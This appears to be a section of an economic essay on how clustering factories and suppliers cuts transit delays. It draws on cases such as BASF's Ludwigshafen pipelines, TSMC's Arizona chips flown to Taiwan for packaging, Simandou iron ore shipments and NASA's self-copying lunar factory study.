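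A liquid piped at one metre per second travels 3 km in 50 minutes. A product that passes through four plants in one complex, each 3 km from the next, spends two and a half hours in pipes. If the plants were in different cities, each of the three trips by rail tank car might take five days with loading and unloading, or 15 days in total. Stock would also sit in tanks at both ends of every trip, whereas inside the complex one plant's output can flow straight into the next.

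Besides saving time, clustering lets BASF's plants use each other's waste heat as steam and removes the need to cool, compress or load dangerous gases for transport. The company might build such sites even if rail freight were instant, so their existence alone doesn't prove that delay is expensive.

Pipes inside the complex don't shorten the trip raw materials make to reach it. About 40% of Ludwigshafen's incoming goods arrive by ship on the Rhine, and a barge from Rotterdam takes two or three days. When the river ran low in 2018, ships could carry only part of their usual load and BASF cut production, which reduced its earnings by about €250 million. BASF's new complex at Zhanjiang, on China's south coast, has a cracker that can make a million tonnes of ethylene a year from naphtha and butane. Tankers can reach the site directly, but their voyages still take days or weeks.

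### Chips from Arizona that fly to Taiwan

Moving only part of a cluster can make the trip longer. TSMC's first fab in Phoenix, Arizona, has made chips in volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). In July 2026 its output included some of the first American-made GB300 processors, which Nvidia sells for AI servers. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reported that these chips still had to go to Taiwan for CoWoS, TSMC's method of packaging processors and memory together. Manufacturers then assemble the servers, some of them in Texas.

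Flying time is a small part of the detour. City of Phoenix's *China Airlines Begins Service to Taipei* lists 15 hours and 20 minutes for a passenger flight from Phoenix to Taipei. Focus Taiwan gives about 12 hours for the direct route, which matches the timetable for the return flight. The freight planning site Fluent Cargo lists about 20 hours for the fastest air cargo from Taichung, in central Taiwan, to Phoenix. With handling and customs, each trip takes about five days, like the air freight from Hefei. The table compares three ways of getting a processor from the fab to a server factory in Texas.

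| Fab | Packaging | Days to packaging | Days to Texas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Taiwan | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Arizona | Taiwan | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Arizona | Arizona | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

The Arizona fab has added about four days of freight to chips that end up in Texas, and local packaging would remove eight. With courier-style handling at three days each way, the detour through Asia would take six days and local packaging would save four. The website 3DTested mentions a "weeks-long turnaround" for wafers sent to Asia, but that is plausible only if it includes the packaging or time spent waiting for it.

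Eight days is about 5% of the roughly 170 days that fabrication, packaging, server assembly and freight take together. At 5% interest, saving eight days on $10 billion of chips is worth $11 million. Nvidia is nevertheless prepaying the American packaging company Amkor $1.5 billion to expand in Arizona (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*). Nvidia must want something other than the time saved, most likely packaging capacity. It has already reserved about 60% of TSMC's advanced packaging, according to Domino Theory. Political pressure to make chips in the United States is probably another reason.

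Faster detection of faults may be worth more than the interest. Amkor's *Fortifying domestic supply chain resilience* promises "rapid yield feedback" to American fabs. A fab that makes 20,000 wafers a month completes about 3,300 during a five-day trip to Taiwan and 330 in half a day. A fault detectable only during packaging could affect that many more wafers before the first ones arrive. Tests at the fab catch many faults earlier, so the benefit applies only to the rest.

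In early December 2026, local packaging was still more than a year away. GeekRadar reports that TSMC began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026 but has not announced which chips it will package there or when. TrendForce, citing the Chinese trade site ESM China, gives 2029 as the target. Mark Lapedus's *TSMC, Amkor Form Packaging/Test Partnership* describes a ten-year agreement under which TSMC can buy packaging from Amkor, whose plant near Phoenix should start production sooner, in early 2028. By then, chips from the first fab will have been flying to Taiwan for about three years. Amkor announced in September 2026 that customer commitments already exceeded the capacity of the plant's first phase. It expects to complete a second phase, almost twice as large, by the end of 2029.

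Once these plants open, memory from South Korea and the boards the chips sit on, mostly from Japan and Taiwan, will have to cross the Pacific to Arizona instead. This will not necessarily lengthen the critical path.

### How much of the delay disappears

| Case | Days before | Days after | Reduction | Inbound materials counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River Rouge, Ford's claim | 14 | 3.4 | 76% | Iron ore from Marquette, without winter storage |
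| River Rouge, from the value of its stock | 53 | 16 | 70% | Everything Ford already owned |
| Hefei motor to Shanghai instead of Texas | 44 | 1 | 98% | None |
| Tesla Shanghai | 28 | 3 | 90% | None beyond tier 1 |
| Four chemical plants joined by pipe | 15 | 0.1 | 99% | None |
| Arizona chips after local packaging starts | 10 | 2 | 80% | None |

All of these figures except Ford's rest partly on estimated trip times, but reductions of 90% or more occur only where the count starts at the supplier's gate. Ford's stock figure includes the most materials and shows the smallest reduction, and it still leaves out the time before Ford bought them. It is therefore reasonable to expect a cluster to remove nine-tenths of the delay between neighbouring factories, but a smaller share of the total delay from the mine to the finished machine.

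### The risk of having everything in one place

A cluster can be safer than a scattered supply chain. Suppose a product needs ten parts, each with only one supplier, and each supplier's location has a 2% chance a year of a disaster that stops production for months. The chance that at least one supplier stops in a given year is 18% if they are in ten different places and 2% if they are all in one place. Scattering suppliers makes production safer only if each part has more than one supplier.

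But when a cluster stops, its firms all stop together, including those that would make the replacement parts. In the spring of 2022, a Covid lockdown closed Tesla's Shanghai factory for about three weeks. Soon after it reopened, production fell again because a wiring supplier in the city had an outbreak. Local sourcing had shortened delivery times for Tesla's parts, but it also meant that one city's rules could stop both the factory and its suppliers.

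A power failure can disrupt production long after the power returns. After a winter storm overloaded the Texas grid in February 2021, Samsung's chip plant in Austin needed about six weeks to return to normal. The same storm shut down most American ethylene production, because so many of the plants that make it are on the Gulf Coast.

Pipes that deliver chemicals quickly can also spread a stoppage quickly. In October 2016 a worker at Ludwigshafen cut into the wrong pipe, and the fire and explosion that followed killed five people. BASF had to shut down both steam crackers, which supply raw materials to much of the site. In 2022, when Russia was reducing its gas exports, BASF warned that the whole complex would have to close if its gas supply fell permanently below about half of its maximum needs.

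For AI chips, the main danger is in Taiwan. Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* reports that Taibao, a city of about 40,000 people in Chiayi county, is becoming one of the world's largest packaging bases. A January 2025 earthquake in the same county cost TSMC about NT$5.3 billion (roughly $160 million), mostly in ruined wafers at its fabs further south. A blockade of Taiwan would be far worse. Until Amkor's plant opens, it would also stop the supply of AI processors from Arizona, because wafers made there cannot get CoWoS packaging anywhere else.

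A fast-growing economy could limit the risk by building two complete clusters rather than spreading one supply chain over two continents. If each cluster has a 2% chance a year of total destruction, an economy with a single cluster has an 18% chance of losing everything within ten years. With two equal clusters, a disaster would usually destroy half the economy, which sets growth back by one doubling time. The chance of losing one of the two is about 4% a year, which lowers the average growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.76. A scattered economy with a 40-day lag on everything grows at 0.73, even if it never suffers a disaster.

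## What keeps a whole industrial economy from fitting in one place?

Makers of motors, gears and robots can cluster within a few hours' drive of each other, but iron mines and the rivers that supply cheap electricity can't be moved. Some machines have only one maker in the world. Many plants are efficient only when they are very large, and building a missing industry locally usually takes much longer than importing its products. Growth eventually weakens all of these limits except geology, because a larger economy can support bigger plants and duplicate more of its suppliers.

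### The materials in a tonne of steel

About 70% of the world's steel comes from blast furnaces and the converters that follow them. Making a tonne this way takes 1,370 kg of iron ore, 780 kg of coal, 270 kg of limestone and 125 kg of scrap, according to worldsteel's *#steelFacts* (2026), for a total of 2,545 kg. Of the material that doesn't become steel, about 400 kg becomes slag and most of the rest leaves as gas.

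Electric furnaces need less ore because they use 710 kg of scrap per tonne of steel, but a fast-growing economy would soon run short of scrap. If the economy doubles every year and its machines last ten years, the machines it scraps were built when it was a thousandth of its present size. Old cars and buildings could help at first, but after a few doublings nearly all the iron would have to come from mines.

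In 1909 the German economist Alfred Weber worked out where a factory should be to keep weight times distance as low as possible. In *The Location of Industries*, each source of materials pulls the factory towards it with a force equal to the weight it supplies, and the customer pulls with the weight of the product. Water and other materials that are available everywhere count only through the weight they add to the product. Weber then defined:

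material index = weight of localised materials ÷ weight of product

If the index is 1 or less, the factory generally belongs near its customers. Steel has an index of about 2.5, so steelworks belong closer to their materials. But a single deposit can be the best site only if its material weighs at least as much as the product and all the other localised materials combined. Iron ore weighs too little, at 1,370 kg against 2,175 kg for the steel and other materials, and coal falls further short. The best site is therefore somewhere in between, often a port that can receive both ore and coal.

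Copper ore is mostly waste, so it has to be processed near the mine. A textbook from Northern Virginia Community College uses copper as its example of this kind of industry. If the ore contains 0.6% copper and the mill recovers 90% of that, a tonne of metal takes about 185 tonnes of ore. A mill near the mine reduces the ore to about four tonnes of concentrate. Smelting removes only another three tonnes, so the smelter can be far away, and much Chilean concentrate spends about five weeks crossing the Pacific to China.

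Cheap electricity matters more than nearby ore in deciding where to smelt aluminium. Smelting a tonne takes about 14,000 kWh, so power that is five cents per kWh cheaper saves $700, far more than it costs to ship the two tonnes of alumina (refined aluminium ore) required. Iceland has no aluminium ore but smelts imported alumina with cheap hydroelectric and geothermal power. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Weber's Location Triangle* notes that Weber's principles for minimising transport costs matter much less in modern manufacturing but still work well for industries with a high material index (the weight of localized inputs relative to the weight of the product).

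### Why fast growth favours shipping the ore

Weber's rule minimises tonne-kilometres, not transit time. Making steel in Guinea instead of China would cut the shipped weight by 27%, but the trip would still take about 44 days. The cargo would be worth five times as much, and the work put into making the steel would also be tied up during the trip.

The table compares the two choices, using the earlier prices of $0.10 per kilogram for ore and $0.70 for steel, and assuming freight costs $25 a tonne.

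| Cargo for each tonne of steel | Freight | Cost of 44 days at 5% interest | Cost of 44 days if the economy doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,370 kg of ore, worth $137 | $34 | $0.80 | $12 |
| 1,000 kg of steel, worth $700 | $25 | $4.20 | $61 |

At today's interest rates, shipping steel costs $29 in total and shipping ore costs $35, so Weber's rule holds. In the economy that doubles every year, shipping steel costs $86 and shipping ore costs $46. Ships, like planes, would also be more expensive to own in that economy, which might halve the difference but wouldn't reverse it. Shipping ore becomes the cheaper option when the doubling time falls to about five years. Counting the coal that Guinea would have to import to make steel would favor shipping ore even more.

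A fast-growing economy should therefore do the heavy sorting at the mine, as copper mills do, and the valuable work near the user.

### From Simandou to Shanghai

The first ship from Guinea's Simandou mine left on 2 December 2025 and reached Majishan, an island terminal near Shanghai, on 17 January. Mining Weekly's *China receives first shipment of Simandou iron-ore* reports that it carried nearly 200,000 tonnes and took 46 days. That is a week longer than the 39 days estimated earlier for this lane and implies an average speed of about 10 knots. The first 24,000 tonnes were then to continue by river to a steelworks in Shanghai, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *First shipment of Simandou iron ore arrives in China* (2026).

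Later trips were not obviously faster. Argus Media reported that the *RTM Cartier* sailed on 5 February, and Rio Tinto's *SimFer's first iron ore reaches the port of Dalian in China* (2026) announced its arrival on 25 March, 48 days later. Another ship waited at anchor for five days before it finished loading, which Argus Media called a notable acceleration.

The mine's planned output is 120 million tonnes a year. At 46 days per voyage, about 15 million tonnes would be at sea at any time, in 75 loaded ships, with a similar number returning empty. The same flow from Australia would need only about 21 loaded ships. But the ore at sea would be worth only about $1.5 billion, while the project cost more than $20 billion, according to Caixin's *Simandou’s First Iron Ore Shipment Arrives in China* (2026).

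China accepts the longer trip from West Africa because it wants more suppliers of iron ore. It gets 80% of its imported ore from Australia and Brazil, and Australia alone supplied 831 million of the 1.3 billion tonnes it imported in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). The Maritime Executive expects the Simandou mine to change the geography of the ore trade by adding a long new route from West Africa (*First Cargo of Iron Ore From Giant Simandou Mine Arrives in China*, 2026).

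### Heavy goods and valuable goods

Longer trips for raw materials are part of a broader trend. Ganapati and Wong (2023), in *How Far Goods Travel*, multiplied the weight of trade between 200 countries by the distance between them. From 1965 to 2020, the weight of trade stayed at about a quarter of a tonne per $1,000 of world output, but tonne-kilometres per dollar of output doubled. This implies that the average tonne's trip lengthened from roughly 2,700 km to 5,400 km. These are straight-line distances, and much of the early data on weight is inferred from prices.

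Raw materials made up 66% of tonne-kilometres in 2020 and accounted for all the growth since 2000. But measured by value times distance, transport of manufactured goods grew by 135% relative to world output between 1965 and 2020, while transport of raw materials grew by only 6%.

Even a very self-contained factory needs distant materials. The Hawthorne Works near Chicago, which opened in 1905, had 40,000 workers in over 100 buildings. It made 43,000 kinds of telephone equipment and nearly all American telephones. But Ganapati and Wong report that it needed 34 raw materials, including rubber, mica and silk, from countries as far away as India and Madagascar.

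As with the ore at River Rouge, the wait for raw materials matters little. A steel machine tool worth $25 per kilogram contains about 14 cents of ore per kilogram, so the ore's 44 days in transit add only about six hours to the tool's value-weighted delay. If robots cut the tool's cost to $2.50 per kilogram, the ore would add more than two days. Ore is also cheap to stockpile, so a late ship needn't stop the furnaces.

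### Machines with a single maker

ASML, in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. It delivers a few dozen a year. Each weighs about 180 tonnes, fills around 40 containers and costs roughly $200 million. That is about $1,100 per kilogram, enough to justify air freight, so the machines usually go by plane. The flight takes a day and installation takes months, so freight delays a new fab very little.

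The larger problem is that a region can't double its advanced fabs unless ASML doubles its output. ASML depends on mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both in Germany. An AI system with all of ASML's drawings and its engineers' knowledge would still need the machines that polish those mirrors to within a fraction of a nanometre. Precision reducers should be much easier to copy. Denain and Rivière point out that their tolerances are in micrometres rather than nanometres and that making them doesn't require clean rooms.

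Geology sometimes leaves an industry with a single source for a material. Most of the crucibles in which wafer makers melt silicon contain very pure quartz from Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped mining there for about two weeks in 2024, but chip production continued, presumably because crucible makers had quartz in stock. A material used in small amounts is easier to stockpile than a machine built to order.

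### Plants that work best when they are big

The minimum efficient scale of a plant is the smallest output at which its cost per unit is close to the lowest possible. It is high for furnaces, chemical reactors and tanks. A tank with twice the diameter holds eight times as much but needs only four times the wall area. As a rule of thumb, the cost of such a plant rises with the 0.6 power of its capacity:

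cost ∝ capacity^0.6

A plant a tenth of the usual size therefore costs a quarter as much, or 2.5 times as much per unit of output.

A large blast furnace makes about 3.6 million tonnes of iron a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that a site making 10 million humanoid robots a year, 600 times the world's output in 2025, would need 110 million square feet of factory space, or about ten square kilometres. If each robot contains 35 kg of steel, the robots would need 350,000 tonnes a year, about a tenth of what the furnace can make. The site's buildings and machine tools would need steel too, but a much smaller site would have trouble using all the iron from one large furnace.

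Building small plants can slow growth more than waiting for freight does. Suppose one type of plant holds a tenth of the economy's capital, and a region builds all its plants of that type at a tenth of the usual size. The region then needs 15% more capital for the same output, which lowers its no-lag growth rate from 0.79 to 0.69. If the region instead imports those plants' products, and they make up a tenth of its goods, a 40-day delay on these imports lowers growth only to about 0.78.

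Manufacturers today face the same choice between exporting from large plants and building smaller ones near each market. Ganapati and Wong find little evidence that manufacturers moved closer to foreign customers as transport became cheaper. But growth reduces the problem, because a region that can use only a tenth of a plant's output today can use all of it once its demand has doubled about 3.3 times.

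### NASA's self-copying lunar factory

A NASA study in the summer of 1980 examined how much of itself a factory on the Moon could make. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 100-ton "seed" factory that would use lunar soil and sunlight to make 100 tons of new factory a year. If each unit built only its own copy, the factory would double in size every year. If all the machines worked together on each new unit, it would grow 2.7-fold a year, because new machines would start work sooner.

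The study group was mainly concerned with closure, the share of its own parts and materials that a system can make. The designers would list every part of the factory and check whether the factory could make enough of it fast enough. Whenever it couldn't, they would add a machine, but that machine would have parts of its own. If each part on the list added half a new part on average, the list would end up twice as long. At 0.9 new parts it would end up ten times as long, and at one or more it would never end. The list must end somewhere, since the world's industry makes all its own machines, but the group didn't know how small a self-sufficient system could be.

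Freitas and Gilbreath also report how much lunar soil the factory would have to process to obtain all the chemical elements it needs.

| Mix of materials | Elements | Soil per kg of factory, for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| American industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Average American use of non-fuel materials | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| NASA's lunar design | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kg of soil was enough for over 90% closure. Nearly all the digging was for the rare elements that made up the last few percent. The group concluded that it might be cheaper to make 90–95% of the factory on the Moon and import the rest as "vitamin parts", which might include chips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

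The often-cited 90–96% closure figure comes from earlier studies of space factories that didn't copy themselves, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. The soil calculation covers only chemical elements, and a factory with plenty of iron and chromium may still be unable to make a good ball bearing.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains why chips are the first thing to import. The equipment to make them weighs tons and produces only ounces, a ratio of about 35,000 to one. A lunar factory that made 96% of its own mass would need only the other 4% shipped from Earth. On Earth, a container ship carries a kilogram across the Pacific for 50 cents, so saving on freight is a poor reason to make that much locally, though avoiding the shipping delay could be a better one.

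### Waiting for the last 5%

Suppose a site on Earth can make 95% of the mass of a copy of itself and imports the other 5% from a supplier 44 days away. If it orders the imported parts only when the rest of the copy is ready, the whole copy is delayed by 44 days. That lengthens a one-year replication cycle to 409 days and a 30-day cycle to 74 days.

The site can avoid the wait by ordering ahead or holding stock. To keep growing for a time T without deliveries, a site of mass M that doubles every D needs:

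stock = 0.05 × M × (2^(T/D) − 1)

For a site with 1,000 tonnes of machinery, that gives:

| Time without deliveries | Stock if the site doubles yearly | Stock if it doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days (one trip by air) | 0.5 tonnes | 6 tonnes |
| 44 days (one trip by sea) | 4.4 tonnes | 86 tonnes |
| 90 days | 9.3 tonnes | 340 tonnes |
| 1 year | 50 tonnes | 205,000 tonnes |

If a site doubles every year, a full year's stock of imports weighs only a twentieth as much as the site. If it doubles every month, the stock needed for one sea voyage already weighs more than a twentieth as much as the site, and a year's stock would weigh 205 times as much. A fast-growing site can therefore store enough to get through a shipping delay, but not a long embargo.

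Measuring closure by mass can overstate a site's independence. Suppose a site imports 5% of its parts by mass. If the imported parts are worth $1,000 per kilogram and the local ones $10, the imports account for 84% of the site's value. Parts that expensive should go by air, which shortens the wait and reduces the stock the site must hold, but the site still depends on distant factories for them.

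### Copying a supplier or waiting for its ships

The site could instead build its own version of the supplier's plant. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new robot factory in China takes six to nine months if cost is no constraint, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. They estimate two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. These estimates assume human engineers and workers.

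Goods can still be shipped in while a local plant is under construction, so comparing the two-year construction time with the 44-day shipping time isn't enough to decide whether to build locally. A growing economy needs more plants anyway, so the main disadvantage of building one near the user is any extra time construction takes there.

Suppose a $1 billion plant makes $1 billion worth of parts a year. The owner can build it in China in nine months or near the user in the West in 24 months. The average dollar is idle for half the construction time, so building in the West leaves it idle for an extra 7.5 months. In return, every shipment arrives 43 days sooner.

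| | 5% interest | Economy doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of slower construction | $32 million | $700 million |
| Yearly gain from faster delivery | $5.9 million | $85 million |
| Present value of that gain, if it lasts forever | $118 million | $123 million |

The local plant is worth building at today's interest rates, but not in the economy that doubles every year, because the money could have grown so much during the extra months. It stops being worthwhile when the doubling time falls below about four years. If the plant took 12 months or less to build, as a converted car plant would, it would be worthwhile even with yearly doubling. Robots that build faster would therefore do more to bring suppliers together than higher freight costs would.

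Like a port terminal, a plant that takes a long time to build may be too small by the time it opens. If demand doubles every year, a plant sized for today's needs would meet 25% of demand when it opened after 24 months of construction, or 59% after nine months.

Copying a whole industry takes longer than copying one plant, because each plant needs suppliers. When Japan cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber in the Second World War, the US government paid for a synthetic rubber industry. Denain and Rivière report that it took four years to build from almost nothing, even with wartime urgency. If the supply had not been cut off, a ship could have brought rubber from Southeast Asia in weeks.

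### Small, self-contained workshops

A more radical way to avoid freight is to make the whole system small. A workshop with lathes, mills, a furnace and robot arms can make most of the parts for another workshop from steel, and those parts travel only a few metres. Its designers could keep the list of materials short, as NASA's group did, by using cast iron and hardened steel instead of dozens of alloys and plastics.

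Small machines can also be faster. If a cutting tool moves at the same speed in a machine half the size, it finishes a half-size part in half the time. Among the proposed self-copying systems that Freitas and Merkle compare, NASA's 100-ton factory was supposed to copy itself in a year, while a machine of about 20 kg would take about four and a half months. Nobody has built either, and by these estimates the smaller one is 5,000 times lighter but only 2.6 times as fast.

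*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) gives a different reason for local production. It imagines "ems", computer emulations of human brains, whose economy doubles every few weeks. Moving goods across a city would seem very slow to an em that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person, which Hanson says encourages "very local production". A one-hour truck trip would feel like 42 days, about as long as the trip from Hefei to Texas. But the em could work on something else during that hour, and the economy would lose no more than one hour's growth. The short doubling time is a better reason to avoid long trips than the speed of thought, but it hardly discourages a truck trip across town.

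The main objection to small workshops is that they would need far more than a few machine tools. *Are self replicating machines feasible* stresses that full closure requires making every component and every tool needed to make the components. A workshop wears out drill bits, grinding wheels and lubricant. It also needs sensors, chips, and steel from furnaces that are efficient only at large scale.

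Simpler designs can slow production too. Machinists prefer carbide cutting tools, which contain tungsten and usually cobalt, because they can cut several times as fast as hardened steel. A workshop that used steel tools instead could make them itself, but would take much longer to make everything else.

A self-contained workshop that removed the whole lag could be less productive than the wider economy and still keep up. In the earlier growth figures, a 40-day lag lengthens the doubling time of a fast-growing economy from 10.5 months to 11.4, so the workshop would fall behind if it were more than about 8% less productive. If the economy could double in 21 days without the lag and takes 41 with it, the workshop could be about half as productive and still keep up. Self-contained workshops therefore make little sense for an economy that doubles once a year, but might make sense for one that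 doubles in weeks.

Freitas and Merkle doubt that large machines could copy themselves profitably. A machine shop might take from about a month to a year to copy itself, so the 20 doublings needed to grow a millionfold would take about two to 20 years. An investor would have to pay skilled people to operate the machines remotely throughout, and would end up with nearly obsolete equipment. Abundant AI would remove most of the wages, but the designs could still go out of date.

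Workshops are more immediately useful for making single missing parts. Suppose a $30,000 robot needs a 2 kg bracket that costs $20 from the usual supplier and $100 from a workshop on the site. Flying in the bracket adds $12 for freight and leaves the robot idle for five days. At 5% interest, the idle time costs $20, so flying in the bracket is cheaper, at $52 in total. In an economy that doubles every year, the same idle time costs $286, so the workshop's bracket is cheaper.
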